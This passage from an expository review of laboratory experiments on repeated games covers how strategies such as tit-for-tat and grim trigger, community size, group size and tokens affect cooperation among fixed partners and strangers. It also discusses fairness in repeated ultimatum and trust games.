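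To see how learning might affect cooperation in the long run, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model in which people update their beliefs about how many others play TFT, then used it to simulate up to 1,000 games in groups of 14. With R = 48, cooperation reached almost 100 per cent at δ = 0.75 but stayed near 40 per cent at δ = 0.5. When the barrier was above one half, cooperation fell to about the level of single-round games. The simulations contain no mutation, so they do not show whether cooperation would later collapse, as it does in models where new strategies keep arising.

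Strategies are difficult to identify from choices alone. If two players always cooperate, nobody can tell whether either would have punished a defection. Researchers list plausible strategies and calculate which mixture was most likely to produce the observed choices, allowing for mistakes. The survey finds that AllD, TFT and grim trigger account for most of the behaviour in 15 of 17 treatments. In the experiment with six combinations, AllD accounted for about nine tenths of behaviour in the least favourable case and none in the most favourable, where TFT was the most common strategy.

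Two strategies that are important in the models were less common. Win-stay, lose-shift never made up a sizeable share, although it does well in many simulations with large populations. AllC was usually rare too. It could still drift in and open the way for AllD, as the models suggest, but this may take far longer than a laboratory session. AllC may also go unnoticed when everyone cooperates.

In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, which the survey reviews, each choice in most treatments had a one in eight chance of being reversed by mistake. Participants in these treatments more often used strategies that overlook a first defection or return to cooperation after punishing. TFT and more complex forgiving strategies accounted for 47 per cent of behaviour without mistakes and 74 per cent with them. This agrees with the models in which mistakes favour forgiveness, but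 the increase came from the more complex strategies, while TFT became less common.

### Partners who change every round

In theory, contagious punishment can sustain cooperation among strangers. Duffy and Ochs tested this with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Players earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the partner earned nothing. The communities had 6 or 14 people and δ was 0.9, so contagious punishment was an equilibrium at both sizes.

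Participants in fixed pairs and those with random partners cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose in fixed pairs and fell towards zero with random partners. In early results that Dal Bó cites, cooperation averaged 55 per cent in fixed pairs and 6 per cent with random partners. Communities of 6 cooperated no more than communities of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed pairs to random partners, cooperation broke down at once, but it recovered easily when they made the opposite switch.

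The strangers failed to cooperate even though many were willing to. In some sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked each participant how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate in a single round for them to cooperate too. Between 50 and 79 per cent gave a number, and the rest said they would never cooperate. The average number was 8, so many of these conditional cooperators would cooperate only if most of the group did. A few people kept trying to restart cooperation at the start of each new game, but some of them gave up over time.

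Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, however, found that anonymous strangers could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing others increased it considerably. In groups of four at δ = 0.95, cooperation was at least as high as the survey's estimates would predict for fixed pairs.

Group size is only one possible reason for the different outcomes. In donation-game terms, b/c was 4 in Camera and Casari's experiment and 2 in Duffy and Ochs's, and Camera and Casari also used a higher δ. The survey estimates that payoffs like Camera and Casari's would produce fairly high cooperation even in single-round games. A later analysis of their data assigned 34 per cent of behaviour to AllC and another 34 per cent to grim trigger or TFT. Because AllC players cooperate unconditionally, they do not spread punishment, so contagious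 punishment may explain only part of the cooperation in that experiment.

In a 2013 experiment, Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni compared groups of up to 32 people. Participants repeatedly had the chance to help someone, and in the larger groups that person changed over time. Larger groups cooperated less, even though the gains from cooperation were the same. The experimenters then introduced tokens with no value of their own. Participants began to give a token in return for help and to ask for one before helping, and cooperation no longer fell with group size. Tokens let people respond to past help without knowing who had given it, so large groups no longer had to rely on punishment spreading through the group.

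### More players in each game

In these experiments with strangers, participants always interacted in pairs, so only the size of the community varied. Duffy and Xie instead kept the community at 12 and varied how many people played together, to test their prediction that larger groups make cooperation easier. At δ = 0.75, contagious punishment deters a first defection in pairs if c is at most 40 per cent of b. This limit rises to 53 per cent in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six.

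In the main part of the experiment, each participant knew that the other 11 players in the community were computer programs following the contagious strategy. With c at half of b, cooperating should earn more than defecting in groups of six but not in pairs. In groups of six, participants learned to cooperate about 90 per cent of the time after the first few games. In pairs, they kept switching to defection during the games, even with experience. The difference between groups of six and groups of three, with c at 60 per cent of b, was in the same direction.

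Most participants could therefore learn when defection would hurt them, as long as they knew how the others would react. Cooperation fell significantly when Duffy and Xie replaced some of the programs with people. This result and the failure of random pairs at Pittsburgh suggest that the main obstacle is uncertainty about whether others will cooperate and punish. Unlike an equilibrium calculation, the invasion barrier accounts for this uncertainty.

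For groups that stay together, most of the evidence that Duffy and Xie review comes from public goods games with a fixed number of rounds. Mark Isaac, James Walker and colleagues compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When a contribution gave each member the same benefit regardless of group size, larger groups contributed at least as large a share of their money as smaller ones. The total benefit of a contribution grew with the group, so this result doesn't contradict models in which members share a fixed benefit and larger groups need longer games to cooperate. Because the number of rounds was fixed, these experiments can't show whether larger groups need a higher δ.

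### Fairness in repeated bargaining

Experiments on repeated bargaining provide less evidence about δ. In a 1999 experiment by Tilman Slembeck, the same two people played the ultimatum game repeatedly. Accepters rejected offers to build a reputation for toughness, giving up money in one round in the hope of better offers later. This supports the assumption that people use refusals to influence future offers. The experiment doesn't show how δ affects fairness, since that would require comparing games with different chances of another round.

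In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it. The survey describes an experiment by Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim in which experienced players trusted more and returned more when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed length. The trust game resembles the repeated mini-ultimatum game in that the two players have different roles, but trusting increases the total amount of money, whereas a fairer offer only divides the same amount differently.

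None of these experiments tests the prediction that fairness falls as δ rises. A direct test would use the repeated mini-ultimatum game with simultaneous choices and fixed roles, and compare values of δ below and above the critical value, δc. With the shares of 0.5 and 0.05 from the earlier examples, δ could be set to 0.3 and 0.9.

The result should depend on how many accepters give in after refusing a low offer. If most kept refusing, as people might to build a tough reputation, the longer game would not make low offers profitable. An experimenter would therefore need to record how long accepters keep refusing as well as how often the players divide equally.
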